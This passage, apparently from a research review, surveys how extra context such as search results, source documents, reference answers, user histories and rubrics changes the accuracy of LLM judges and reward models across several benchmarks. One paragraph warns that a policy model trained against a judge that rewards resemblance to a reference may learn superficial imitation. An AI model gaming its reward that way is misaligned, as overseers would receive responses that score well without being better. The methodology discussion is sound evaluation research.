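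The judges in that experiment had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so they had a lot to gain from looking things up. Models with more knowledge may benefit less or even do worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models for numerical estimates, a different task from judging responses, and compared the estimates they made with and without web search. The estimate made with search was better only 39.8% of the time. Search raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in the settings used, seemed to benefit, and its improvement could be due to chance. The experiment used only 25 questions from each dataset.

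The safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since explanatory notes helped them with recent slang but not with regional terms. The notes changed the judges' verdicts about twice as often on the recent material. Within each set of requests, the notes also changed verdicts more often when the request contained words that are rare in web text, a rough measure of what a model is likely to have learned. With the notes, two less capable models, Command A and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so adding a short explanation could be cheaper than using a bigger judge for this kind of work.

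The judges that changed their verdicts more readily when given relevant notes also tended to do so when the notes were irrelevant. Nemotron-safety-guard, a model trained specifically for safety judging, changed its verdicts the most in all four experiments that Alloula and colleagues compared. A builder who picks a judge because it responds well to new information may therefore get one that also responds to useless information.

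### Relevance and volume

Irrelevant notes barely affected the safety judges' overall accuracy, but an irrelevant source document did much more harm in Kumar and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth. With no source, Gemini made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer. With another answer's source, of about the same length as the true one, it made 20.9. With the true source it made 7.5. (The counts are high partly because Kumar and colleagues ran the judge three times and kept every complaint. The figure for the wrong source also comes from a smaller set of answers.)

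The wrong source raised the share of errors the judge found from 61% to 76%, compared with 92% for the true source. The wrong source contained no information about those errors, so the judge probably caught more of them by chance because it flagged more of the text.

The two studies' results probably differ because the extra text appears to serve a different purpose in each. The definition of an unrelated slang word gives a safety judge no reason to call a request unsafe, but labelling a passage as the source encourages a judge to object.

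Extra documents did much less harm when the true source was among them. The judge found 92.3% of errors with the source alone, and 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3% when Kumar and colleagues added 2, 5 and 10 irrelevant documents. Even with ten, it kept about 85% of the improvement from having the source. It also found nearly as many errors when given only the most relevant tenth of the source. Over this range, including the right passage matters far more than limiting the text around it.

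This bears on what to do when a system can't be sure which document is the right one. Suppose it has three candidates, one of which is the true source, and can show the judge either its best guess or all three. A right guess lets the judge find 92.3% of errors and a wrong one 76.1%, while all three together give 90.3%. Showing all three therefore finds more errors unless the guess is right at least

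(90.3 − 76.1) / (92.3 − 76.1) ≈ 88%

of the time. With eleven candidates the threshold is about 69%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, but a wrong guess is costly there too, with nearly three times as many false complaints as the true source. If the true source may not be among the candidates at all, showing the judge nothing could be the safer choice.

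## Reference answers

A reference answer helps most when a question has only one right answer, because the judge just has to check whether the response agrees with the reference. When many responses are acceptable, a response can differ from the reference without being wrong. Kumar and colleagues tested both situations with the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One test used 632 sentences from the FRANK news summaries, with the dataset's human-written summary of each article as the reference. The other test used 500 pairs of correct and false answers to HaluEval questions, with a supporting text as the source and the correct answer as the reference.

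| Shown to the judge | FRANK: faulty sentences found | FRANK: sound sentences flagged | FRANK: balanced accuracy | HaluEval: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On HaluEval, adding the reference to the supporting text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, and two repeats gave 0.051 and 0.048. The reference alone did even better, partly because the correct answers being judged repeat the reference, so the judge can pass them by noticing the match. With the reference alone, the judge wrongly flagged only 4% of correct answers. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference alone (88%) than with the supporting text alone (85%).

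On FRANK, the reference didn't help the judge by itself, and adding it to the article made the judge worse. With both, the judge found more of the faulty sentences, but its false alarm rate rose from 31% to 70%. This cancelled about three quarters of the gain in balanced accuracy from the article.

### Why a correct summary can mislead

Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that a reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed a port and injured three people, and the reference mentions only the port. A candidate summary that mentions the injuries is accurate, but a judge comparing it with the reference will find no support for that detail.

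This accounts for the poor result with the reference alone. It doesn't explain why the judge kept making the same mistake when it also had the article, which would have confirmed the injuries. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge makes the easier comparison. The two summaries are short texts of the same kind, whereas checking a sentence against an article requires finding the right passage first. They didn't test this interpretation separately. They did find that the judge's false alarm rate with both texts was closer to its rate with only the reference (15 points away) than to its rate with only the article (39 points away).

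If the explanation is right, the judge gives weak evidence too much weight. Telling the judge that the reference leaves out many true things, and seeing whether the false alarms fall, could test this.

The result held up when Kumar and colleagues repeated it twice, with the judge that had both texts scoring 0.619 and 0.627. But FRANK is one dataset of news summaries, and they tried only one judge on it. The scores also depend on automatic matching of complaints to errors, as on RAGTruth. A second matching model accepted about 20 percentage points fewer matches, both for the judge without the article and for the judge with it, so the comparison between those two probably holds. For an open-ended task like summarising, it would still be sensible to test a reference before adding it to a prompt that already has the source.

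### Showing the judge the question

A judge may also compare a response with its own answer. In the side experiment where Gemini did worse by 0.145 with the question than without it, the loss came from correct HaluEval answers that it wrongly flagged. It flagged 54% of them with the question and 20% without it, while the share of false answers it caught rose only from about 78% to 83%.

Kumar and colleagues had predicted that hiding the question would make the judge worse. They now suspect that seeing the question leads the judge to recall an answer and then reject any response that differs from it. The difference in prompt wording could also be a cause. On RAGTruth, showing the question changed the F1 scores of three judges by less than 0.02 in either direction.

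The judge's balanced accuracy of 0.790 without the question is also strange, because nobody can tell whether "Paris" is a correct answer without knowing the question. The score suggests that HaluEval's false answers look different from its correct ones, perhaps in length or phrasing, and that the judge could detect this. If so, hiding the question might help on this dataset but hurt on nearly all others.

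### Questions the judge can't answer

If judges compare responses with their own answers, they should grade poorly on questions they get wrong themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Judges then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference that a person had written or corrected.

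The table gives the judges' agreement with the analysts, where 1 would be perfect. The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.12.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
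| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, all three judges did much worse on the questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A human-written reference removed most or all of that gap. The judge's own reference helped GPT-4o and Phi-4 little on these questions, as one would expect, since it usually contains the same mistake. Llama improved more, from 0.21 to 0.34, but was still far behind.

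A good reference can matter more than a good judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. This differs from FRANK because the questions have definite answers and the references show the working as well as the result. The figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of the human references, since the analysts had read the same references before marking the responses.

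Average agreement can hide the problem. If a judge can answer 90% of a test's questions, its overall agreement will look good even if its verdicts on the other 10% are nearly worthless. Those are also likely to be the hard questions, where accurate grading matters most for evaluating a strong new model.

### Wrong references

References contain mistakes more often than their users might expect. GPT-4 wrote the references for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 of these references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

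One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct calculation is

½ |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ |−3 − 3| = 3.

The MT-Bench reference answer drops the first minus sign, gets ½ |3 − 3| = 0 and concludes that the three points lie on a line. A judge that followed this reference would mark every correct response wrong, so it would do better to ignore it.

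Having experts write everything avoids such errors, but it is expensive. Each of the 160 new business and finance questions took about an hour to create, and people had to verify every answer at least twice. This may be worth the expense for a test set that a company will use for years, but it is less practical for the many thousands of prompts in a training run.

### References that contradict the judge

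A judge should notice when a wrong reference conflicts with its own knowledge. But sometimes the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example after a new champion has won a title. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle such conflicts. They told thirteen judges to grade answers against a reference, and replaced the true reference with a different one.

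For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judges then graded one answer that named the replacement and one that named Buffon. Since the task was to follow the reference, the answer naming the replacement counted as correct and the one naming Buffon as incorrect.

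A judge that gives every answer the same verdict scores 50% on this test. One that ignores the reference and grades perfectly from memory scores zero, because it gets both answers the wrong way round. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | True reference | Random replacement | True reference (plausible set) | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
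| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Most of the errors came from judges rejecting answers that matched the reference exactly. In one case, the answer and the reference both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge marked the answer incorrect.

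The cause does seem to be what the judge believes. Lee and colleagues also replaced the reference with the judge's own mistaken answer, and accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could do the comparison reliably when the reference agreed with them. Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Fortunately, it fell least on questions about facts that change quickly, where the reference is most likely to be newer than the judge's training.

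Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random replacements, a firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. With plausible replacements, the step-by-step prompt reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. Reasoning apparently made the model more likely to disregard the reference when it was absurd.

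Choosing a different model worked much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so the problem may largely be limited to older or cheaper judges. A larger model did not always help, since some lost more than smaller models in the same family.

These scores measure how closely a judge follows the reference, which builders only sometimes want. A judge that rejects Joyce John II as a great goalkeeper fails Lee and colleagues' test, but it would also have caught the mistake about the triangle. GPT-5 scored nearly perfectly, so it would probably follow a wrong reference when told to. It may be safest to have the judge report any conflict between the reference and its own answer so that a person can check those items.

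Shah and colleagues' judges made the opposite mistake when they relied on an incomplete record over the documents they were given. Whether a judge gives its context too much or too little weight seems to depend on how strong its conflicting prior beliefs are.

### Responses that resemble the reference

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge that rewards resemblance to it. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ComplexEval, a benchmark that tests for this bias and for biases caused by rubrics. Its basic part has 1,056 pairs of responses across 12 kinds of task, and in each pair one response is known to be better. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references.

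Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then edited the weaker response in each pair to look more like the reference. For open questions, its instructions allowed at most three changes, such as borrowing a few terms or copying how the reference introduces its points. It was not supposed to alter the facts or the reasoning. Six judges scored the original and the edited pairs, with and without the reference.

| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs, no reference | Effect of reference | Accuracy on edited pairs, no reference | Effect of reference |
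|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1% | +2.67 | 60.9% | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | +4.74 | 59.7% | −1.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | +3.12 | 56.7% | −0.19 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6% | +4.00 | 62.1% | −1.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | +0.57 | 64.3% | −4.50 |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | +2.75 | 64.9% | −1.00 |

The reference raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 points on the original pairs and lowered it by 0.2 to 4.5 points on the edited ones. The smallest drop, 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini, is a net difference of two pairs, so it is no evidence of harm for that model.

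Most of the drop in accuracy on the edited pairs came from the edits themselves, which lowered it by 6 to 11 points even when the judges saw no reference. The edits may have made the weaker responses look better to any reader, or they may have actually improved some of them, in which case the original labels may no longer be right.

The benchmark has a more advanced part, with 400 responses to harder tasks. There Li and colleagues looked for three separate biases connected with references:

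- Format bias means favouring responses that share the reference's style. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote flawed solutions to Olympiad maths problems in the style of the official solutions, keeping the errors. GPT-4o-mini then lost track of an error it had previously located in 55% of cases, compared with 8% for solutions left unaltered. For the other four judges, the figure was between 27% and 40%, compared with 8–27%.
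- Solution fixation bias means marking down valid responses that take a different approach from the reference. The test actually measured the reverse, a reward for copying. After DeepSeek-R1 worked the main events of a highly ranked story into other stories, their scores rose by at least half a point in 19–53% of cases, compared with 4–19% for unaltered stories.
- Stereotype amplification bias means that background information sets off a judge's stereotypes. In role-played dialogues, adding stereotyped behaviour raised scores only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than making no change. The stereotypes came from character profiles, so this says little about reference answers.

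The maths result is the most convincing, because a wrong step is wrong in any style. The story result is less convincing, because a better plot may deserve extra credit. In one example, a curious traveller who visits a design studio became a troubled woman with a blank journal, and QwQ's score rose from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues think the changes cheapened the story, but other readers could disagree. The role-play rubric also penalises reactions that depart from the original dialogue, so a judge that rewards matching events in role-play is following its instructions.

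This part of the benchmark compares altered responses with unaltered ones. It doesn't compare judging with and without the reference, so it can't show how much of the effect the reference caused.

### What edited responses say about ordinary use

The edited pairs show that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters. If the reference adds g points on ordinary pairs and costs l points on edited ones, it helps overall as long as the share of pairs that resemble the edited ones is below

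g / (g + l).

For DeepSeek-V3 this is 4.74 / (4.74 + 1.66), or about 74%. For four of the other judges it is between 73% and 94%. Only DeepSeek-R1, at 11%, would lose accuracy if a modest share of the pairs it judged resembled the edited ones. These figures are rough because the underlying effects are small.

The share is probably well below 73% in ordinary use. Li and colleagues edited only the weaker response in each pair. Good responses usually resemble a good reference more than bad ones do, so a judge that rewards resemblance will often pick the better response, though for a poor reason. Li and colleagues also took more samples from the kinds of task where trial edits had changed accuracy most.

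The main exception is training, where a model rewarded by a judge that favours resemblance to the reference may learn the same superficial imitation that GPT-4o-mini produced on request. The share of such responses could then grow, even if it was negligible at the start. To check for this, people could regularly grade a sample of the responses that the judge scores highly.

On edited pairs, the reference hurt the two reasoning models from Qwen and DeepSeek more than it hurt the ordinary models from the same developers. In Lee and colleagues' test, the thinking version of Qwen3 did much better than the ordinary version. Both results would make sense if reasoning models rely more on the reference, which helps when the task is to follow it and hurts when a bad response imitates it. A warning may not be enough to prevent this reliance. Li and colleagues describe a judge that compared a dialogue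 with the reference point by point, even though its prompt said that the reference might contain errors.

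## User history and earlier conversation

An assistant that remembers its users should answer the same question differently for different people. An evaluator needs information about the user to judge whether it has, so builders may give it the user's earlier messages, past choices or a written profile. This material is harder to use than a reference answer, which shows what a good response looks like. With a user's old messages, the evaluator has to work out which ones still matter and what they imply about the new request.

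### Past posts as a profile

Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with a list of about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. It also comes with a profile, which consists of the ten earlier posts by the user that a search model rated most relevant. Gemini 3 Flash had these posts when it wrote two responses to each question, a preferred one meant to cover the listed points and a rejected one meant to avoid them.

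One doctoral student asked whether to tell their supervisor that they were bored with the PhD. The preferred response recommended talking openly with the supervisor, while the rejected one suggested reshaping the research and left the supervisor out. Both responses mentioned real details from the student's earlier posts.

Human graders gave the preferred responses at least 4.8 out of 5 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones less than 1.5. The two sets were closer in general quality. Helpfulness, for example, averaged 4.9 or more for preferred responses and 4.3 to 4.6 for rejected ones.

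Without the profile, the best accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on the lifestyle questions. It had also written the responses, which may have helped. Most of the other evaluators scored between 60% and 75%. They could beat chance without knowing the user because almost anyone would want some of the points, such as advice on talking to the supervisor.

Ma and colleagues then added the ten posts to the prompt, and accuracy was lower than without them across the families of reward models they tested. They attribute the drop to train–test mismatch. That is plausible, but they didn't test another user's posts or neutral text of the same length, so distraction or length could also be the cause.

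The way Ma and colleagues made the pairs suggests another possible cause. Both responses use true details from the user's posts, so an evaluator given the posts will find support for the rejected response too. If it rewards any correct mention of the user's past, the posts could make the rejected response look better.

Gemini 3 Flash still chose correctly 98–99% of the time when it had the true list of points along with the profile. This task is much easier, because the responses were written to cover or avoid exactly those points, but the result suggests that the hard part is working out from the posts what the user wants.

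It is also unclear how much accuracy on this benchmark matters in practice. Ma and colleagues had six scalar reward models each pick the best of 16 responses without seeing profiles. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six but made the second-best picks. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the picks was only 0.26, but six models are too few to estimate it well.

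### Conversations with parts missing

Liu and colleagues tested evaluators on PersEvalBench, a set of 403 invented conversations that average 27 turns and each end in a new request. Each conversation contains the evidence needed to judge the response. In about 40% of them, the user says outright what matters. In the rest, the evaluator has to infer it, for example from a choice the user made, or piece it together from several turns. Earlier information may still apply to the new request, carry over from a related task, or no longer apply. In one conversation, a user who rents out a holiday home insists on a strict no-refunds policy for peak dates. Later, while planning a family dinner, the user asks whether to check a restaurant's cancellation terms. A response that mentions the user's rental policy uses accurate but irrelevant information.

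For each conversation there is one sound response and one with a deliberate error. The judge has to say whether a response used the history properly, used too little of it, or used something that should not apply. Liu and colleagues gave five LLM judges different parts of the conversation:

| Shown to the judge | Errors recognised | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 47% | 22.1% |
| Request and the six turns before it | 57% | 30.6% |
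| Whole conversation | 56% | 12.6% |
| Whole conversation, relevant turns highlighted | 59% | 12.5% |
| Request and relevant turns only | 57% | 24.0% |

The false alarm rates are averages over all five judges, except the rate for the whole conversation without highlighting. That rate and the shares of errors recognised are averages over the four judges with published individual results.

Showing the judges the six most recent turns raised the false alarm rate by 8.5 points compared with showing them no history. It also raised the share of errors they recognised by about 10 points, so the judges had mostly become more likely to object, whether or not there was an error. In 65% of the conversations, the latest relevant turn came at least nine turns before the request, so the judges saw none of the relevant turns.

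In a further test on 50 conversations, Liu and colleagues deleted the turns in which the user had expressed the relevant preference, along with the assistant's replies to them. False alarms rose from 12.4% to 67.6%. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns raised them only to 14.4%, so the shorter length does not explain the larger rise.

With no conversation, the false alarm rate on these 50 was 20.8%. Judges can do much worse with partial history than with none. They passed the sound response and correctly diagnosed the faulty one in 39% of pairs when they had no conversation, 20% when they had the conversation without its relevant turns, and 64% when they had all of it.

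This probably happens because a sound response follows a preference the user stated in an earlier turn that the judge can't see. If the judge reads a long conversation and doesn't find that preference, it concludes that the assistant made it up. A judge that sees only the request has less reason to think so. Shah and colleagues' judges made a similar mistake when they treated a gap in an incomplete record as proof that no replacement existed. Telling the judge that earlier turns are missing might reduce these false alarms, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

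Many applications keep only the latest part of a long conversation to save space or money. If the assistant saw the whole history but the judge sees only the end, the judge is likely to penalise the assistant for using details from earlier in the conversation.

Showing the judge only the relevant turns didn't solve the problem either. False alarms were about twice as common as with the whole conversation. Liu and colleagues read 50 of them and traced 78% to missing context. In some cases, the judge called a detail unsupported because it came from a deleted turn. The judge may need more than the turns that decide the verdict to check a response.

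### Finding the right turn and misreading it

Highlighting the relevant turns increased the share of errors that judges recognised by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points, depending on the judge. Highlighting should have helped more if the judges had mainly been overlooking those turns.

The judges' explanations also suggest that they found the right parts of the user's history but misinterpreted them. When a response had used too little of the history, the judges made the opposite criticism in 26.6% of cases, saying it had used something that should not apply. Liu and colleagues read all 173 of these explanations. In every one, the judge cited something the user had said but misjudged whether it applied, how broadly it applied or how much weight it deserved. Some of the responses also contained an unintended error of the kind the judge named, but the rate was still about 20% after those cases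 were removed.

Two graduate students did the same task on 100 of the conversations, reading each one in full. The table compares their average with the four judges' results. The headings give the number of faulty responses.

| | Too little use of history (36) | Use of history that should not apply (40) | Outdated or wrongly weighted history (24) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
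| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

People were far better than the judges at noticing that a response had neglected something. Each person recognised 34 of the 36 such errors, while the best of the four judges recognised 23. One such response recommends a gym's nutrition station for a user's daughter, whose severe peanut allergy the user has mentioned repeatedly. The response reads well and nothing in it looks wrong, so the judge has to recall the allergy without any cue from the response.

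Kimi and GLM-5 did better than the people at recognising uses of history that should not apply, though Kimi also raised nearly five times as many false alarms. Some of this difference may come from the benchmark's labels. In a separate exercise, the two students judged how much each piece of user information should count, and even after resolving their disagreements, they agreed with the benchmark only 86% of the time. A reader who doesn't mind an unnecessary reference to an old conversation would not flag many of these "errors".

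The comparison has other limits. The students labelled the outdated and wrongly weighted cases in a separate round, which may have made those cases easier. They also always had the whole conversation, so the results don't show whether people raise more false alarms when part of it is missing.

The judges had the most trouble assessing how strongly or broadly a piece of information applied. Kimi recognised 59% of these errors, compared with 73% of errors about whether the information applied at all, for example because it concerned another person or was out of date. In one case, a user with severe social anxiety needs private sessions and has added that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". When she then asks for help finding a dermatologist urgently, the response makes the practitioner's sex the main consideration. The four judges caught between 11% and 43% of errors of this type,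 where a mild preference dominates the answer.

Judges did much better when they compared two responses directly. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they gave the sound one a higher score in only 63% of pairs, and 36% were ties. When they saw both responses together, given the same user history, they chose the sound one 89% of the time. Pairwise evaluation is therefore worth considering for personalised responses, although the better response in a pair may still be poor.

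### Choices, demographics and memories

Liu and colleagues' judges raised fewer false alarms when given the full history, while Ma and colleagues' reward models did worse when given ten old posts. The two studies used different evaluators and different kinds of history. PersEvalBench conversations include the evidence needed to reach the right judgment, though the user states it directly in fewer than half of them. Using the old posts requires guessing, from a user's past questions on one topic, what they would want in an answer on another.

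A user's past choices between responses are closer to what a judge has to predict. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared such choices with other kinds of information about the user. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to several language models and rated the replies. Three Llama models of different sizes had to predict which of two replies a user had preferred:

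| Shown to the judge | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Notes on the user from earlier conversations | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Selected earlier choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

All the figures are low because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five LLM judges had disagreed. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.25 points.

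With the largest model, past choices beat demographic details by 3.9 points, and nothing else in the table improved on having no information about the user. Ryan and colleagues conclude that interaction history is more valuable to collect than demographics. But the smallest model did about 3 points better with demographics. It may have been unable to infer much from a handful of past choices, whereas a line about someone's age or country takes less interpretation.

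The system selected which of the user's past choices to include in this test. It had the model explain each earlier choice, discarded the examples the model predicted wrongly, and kept the set that best predicted the user's other choices. This selection may account for much of the gain.

More of this kind of history helped. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, the 70-billion-parameter judge gained nearly 0.8 points of accuracy for each additional past choice between 2 and 15. These prompts also included a short written description of the user. Ryan and colleagues found no public dataset with hundreds of conversations per person, so they could not test this at that scale.

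Many assistants instead store fragments of past activity and search them when a new request arrives. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these memories help a judge choose the response that suits the user. They wrote profiles for 200 invented users, and human annotators chose the better response in each of 8,298 pairs. Language models then made the same choices with the written profile, with retrieved memories, or with neither. The profile improved accuracy on every type of task, but in most cases the models were about as accurate with memories as with no information.

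Tao and colleagues suggest that the models had to infer preferences from scattered fragments, some of them irrelevant or contradictory. Their own example points to a simpler problem, which is that the search can miss the relevant information. A user from north-east China asks what to eat to recover after skiing, and the search returns material about a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the user comes from. Even an ideal judge would have no basis for preferring the response that suits a cold region and its cooking.

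The memories were also texts from social media, reviews and forums that a language model had picked as likely to interest the invented user, and they may have contained little that would help decide between two responses. The annotators, however, saw the profile when they chose. The profile's advantage shows that models can use a clear statement of the relevant facts, but not that a profile written from real user data would work as well.

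Some reward models also did well with the profile in their input. One with 70 billion parameters reached 79.0%, close to the 80.0% of GPT-4.1, the best LLM judge in the test. These scores don't rule out Ma and colleagues' explanation that reward models can't handle profiles, because Tao and colleagues reported no results for reward models without the profile, and a model could score well on some of the pairs without reading it. On the easiest questions written for a particular user, choosing the response that another reward model rated as more verbose would have been right 84% of the time.

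### Training on one user's history

Developers can also train a reward model on the user's history instead of putting the history in the prompt. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) tested this on tasks where a system imitates a particular person's writing. The system generated up to 30 candidates, and a reward model picked one. Quality was measured by how many words and phrases the pick shared with what the person had actually written.

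On LaMP-4, a headline-writing task, ordinary reward models picked about as well as random choice, or worse, whether one model was trained on everyone's data or a separate model was trained for each user. Word overlap with the original headline is a narrow measure, since a headline can suit a writer's style and share few words with the original. However, always picking the candidate with the most overlap gave much better results, so better candidates were available.

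Zhang and He explain such failures with a formula for the expected quality of the pick from N candidates:

U(N) ≈ μ + ρσc√(ln N).

Here μ is the candidates' average quality, σ is how much their quality varies, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. Generating more candidates doesn't improve the picks if ρ is zero, and makes them worse if ρ is negative.

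On another task, writing titles for academic papers, the model trained on everyone's data had a negative correlation for 46% of requests. Training a separate model for each user reduced this to 37%. On product reviews, however, the separate models made worse choices overall than the shared one, and for a quarter of the users their scores were nearly constant and gave almost no guidance. A single person's history may be too small or too inconsistent to train on in the ordinary way.

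Zhang and He got better results by having each user's model predict its own uncertainty as well as a score. During training, an example with a high predicted variance σ² has less influence, because the correction to the score is divided by σ². This σ² is the model's uncertainty about one example and is separate from the σ in the formula above. With 30 candidates, the new models closed 51% to 84% of the gap between a random pick and the best possible one, depending on the task.

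## Long instructions and rubrics

When a judge keeps making the same mistake, the easiest fix is to add a paragraph to its instructions. The paragraph might add criteria, procedure or explanation. For example, a judge might be told only to prefer the more accurate of two summaries. Adding "prefer the shorter summary" gives it a second criterion. Telling it to compare length only when both summaries are accurate gives it a procedure. Explaining that a summary is accurate if the article supports every claim in it clarifies the first criterion. Experiments often change more than one of these at once, so it can be hard to tell which change helped or hurt.

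### A full procedure or a single criterion

Xu and colleagues compared judging by a four-step procedure with judging by a single criterion on ContextualJudgeBench, their benchmark of 2,000 pairs of responses, either answers or summaries, based on a supplied text. In the procedure, the judge first checks for refusals, which are right only if the text lacks the information needed to answer. If both responses attempt an answer, the judge should prefer the one more faithful to the text. If they tie, it should prefer the more complete one, and then the more concise one.

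Xu and colleagues knew which step should decide each pair, so they could also give the judges a prompt with only that criterion. The table shows the average consistent accuracy of 20 models. Random choice would score 25%.

| What decides the pair | Full procedure | Deciding criterion only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, when the text contains the answer | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Refusal, when it doesn't | 33.1% | 46.2% |
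| Faithfulness of answers | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| Faithfulness of summaries | 41.6% | 41.3% |
| Completeness of answers | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| Completeness of summaries | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| Conciseness of answers | 20.8% | 54.1% |
| Conciseness of summaries | 26.6% | 38.7% |

Overall accuracy rose from about 40% with the full procedure to 46% with single-criterion prompts, and nearly all of the increase came from conciseness. With the full procedure, the judges did worse than chance at choosing the more concise answer, probably because they tend to favour long responses. The worse answer in these pairs averaged 281 tokens and the better one 116. However, the single-criterion prompts also added a rule that a response should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for, which may explain part of the gain.

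Accuracy rose by 13 points on unanswerable questions, where refusing was right, but fell by 14 points on answerable ones, where refusing was wrong, so the judges had mostly become more willing to choose a refusal. Atla-Selene-8B, a small model trained for judging, went from 26% to 88% on the unanswerable questions and from 74% to 8% on the answerable ones. The short prompt defined a correct refusal but left out completeness, which would have counted against unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the comparison, changed by about one point on each kind of question.

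The comparison also gives the short prompt an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because a builder doesn't normally know which criterion will decide a pair.

Judges can reach the right verdict without following the procedure. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when only verdicts based on the right criterion counted. The judges usually used the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but often didn't for completeness or conciseness.

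Requiring the judge to decide whether each response was faithful before comparing them barely changed accuracy, even on the faithfulness pairs. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.8% to 51.4%. More than half of that gain came from better judgments of conciseness. The weaker GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.4%.

### Rubrics on ordinary and edited responses

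Li and colleagues tested rubrics on the same 1,056 pairs they had used to test reference answers. They again had GPT-4o-mini edit the weaker responses, this time to earn a higher score under the rubric without fixing their faults. For open questions, the edits could add trivial facts, academic synonyms or phrases such as "research suggests".

| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs, no rubric | Effect of rubric | Accuracy on edited pairs, no rubric | Effect of rubric |
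|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1% | −0.25 | 65.0% | −0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | +0.54 | 67.2% | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | +3.28 | 63.6% | −0.11 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6% | +1.68 | 68.7% | −2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | +0.40 | 71.5% | −2.21 |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | +0.57 | 71.3% | −0.14 |

On the original pairs, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.25 points to a gain of 3.28. For four of the six judges, the net change was six pairs or fewer. The average gain was 1 point, compared with 3 points for reference answers.

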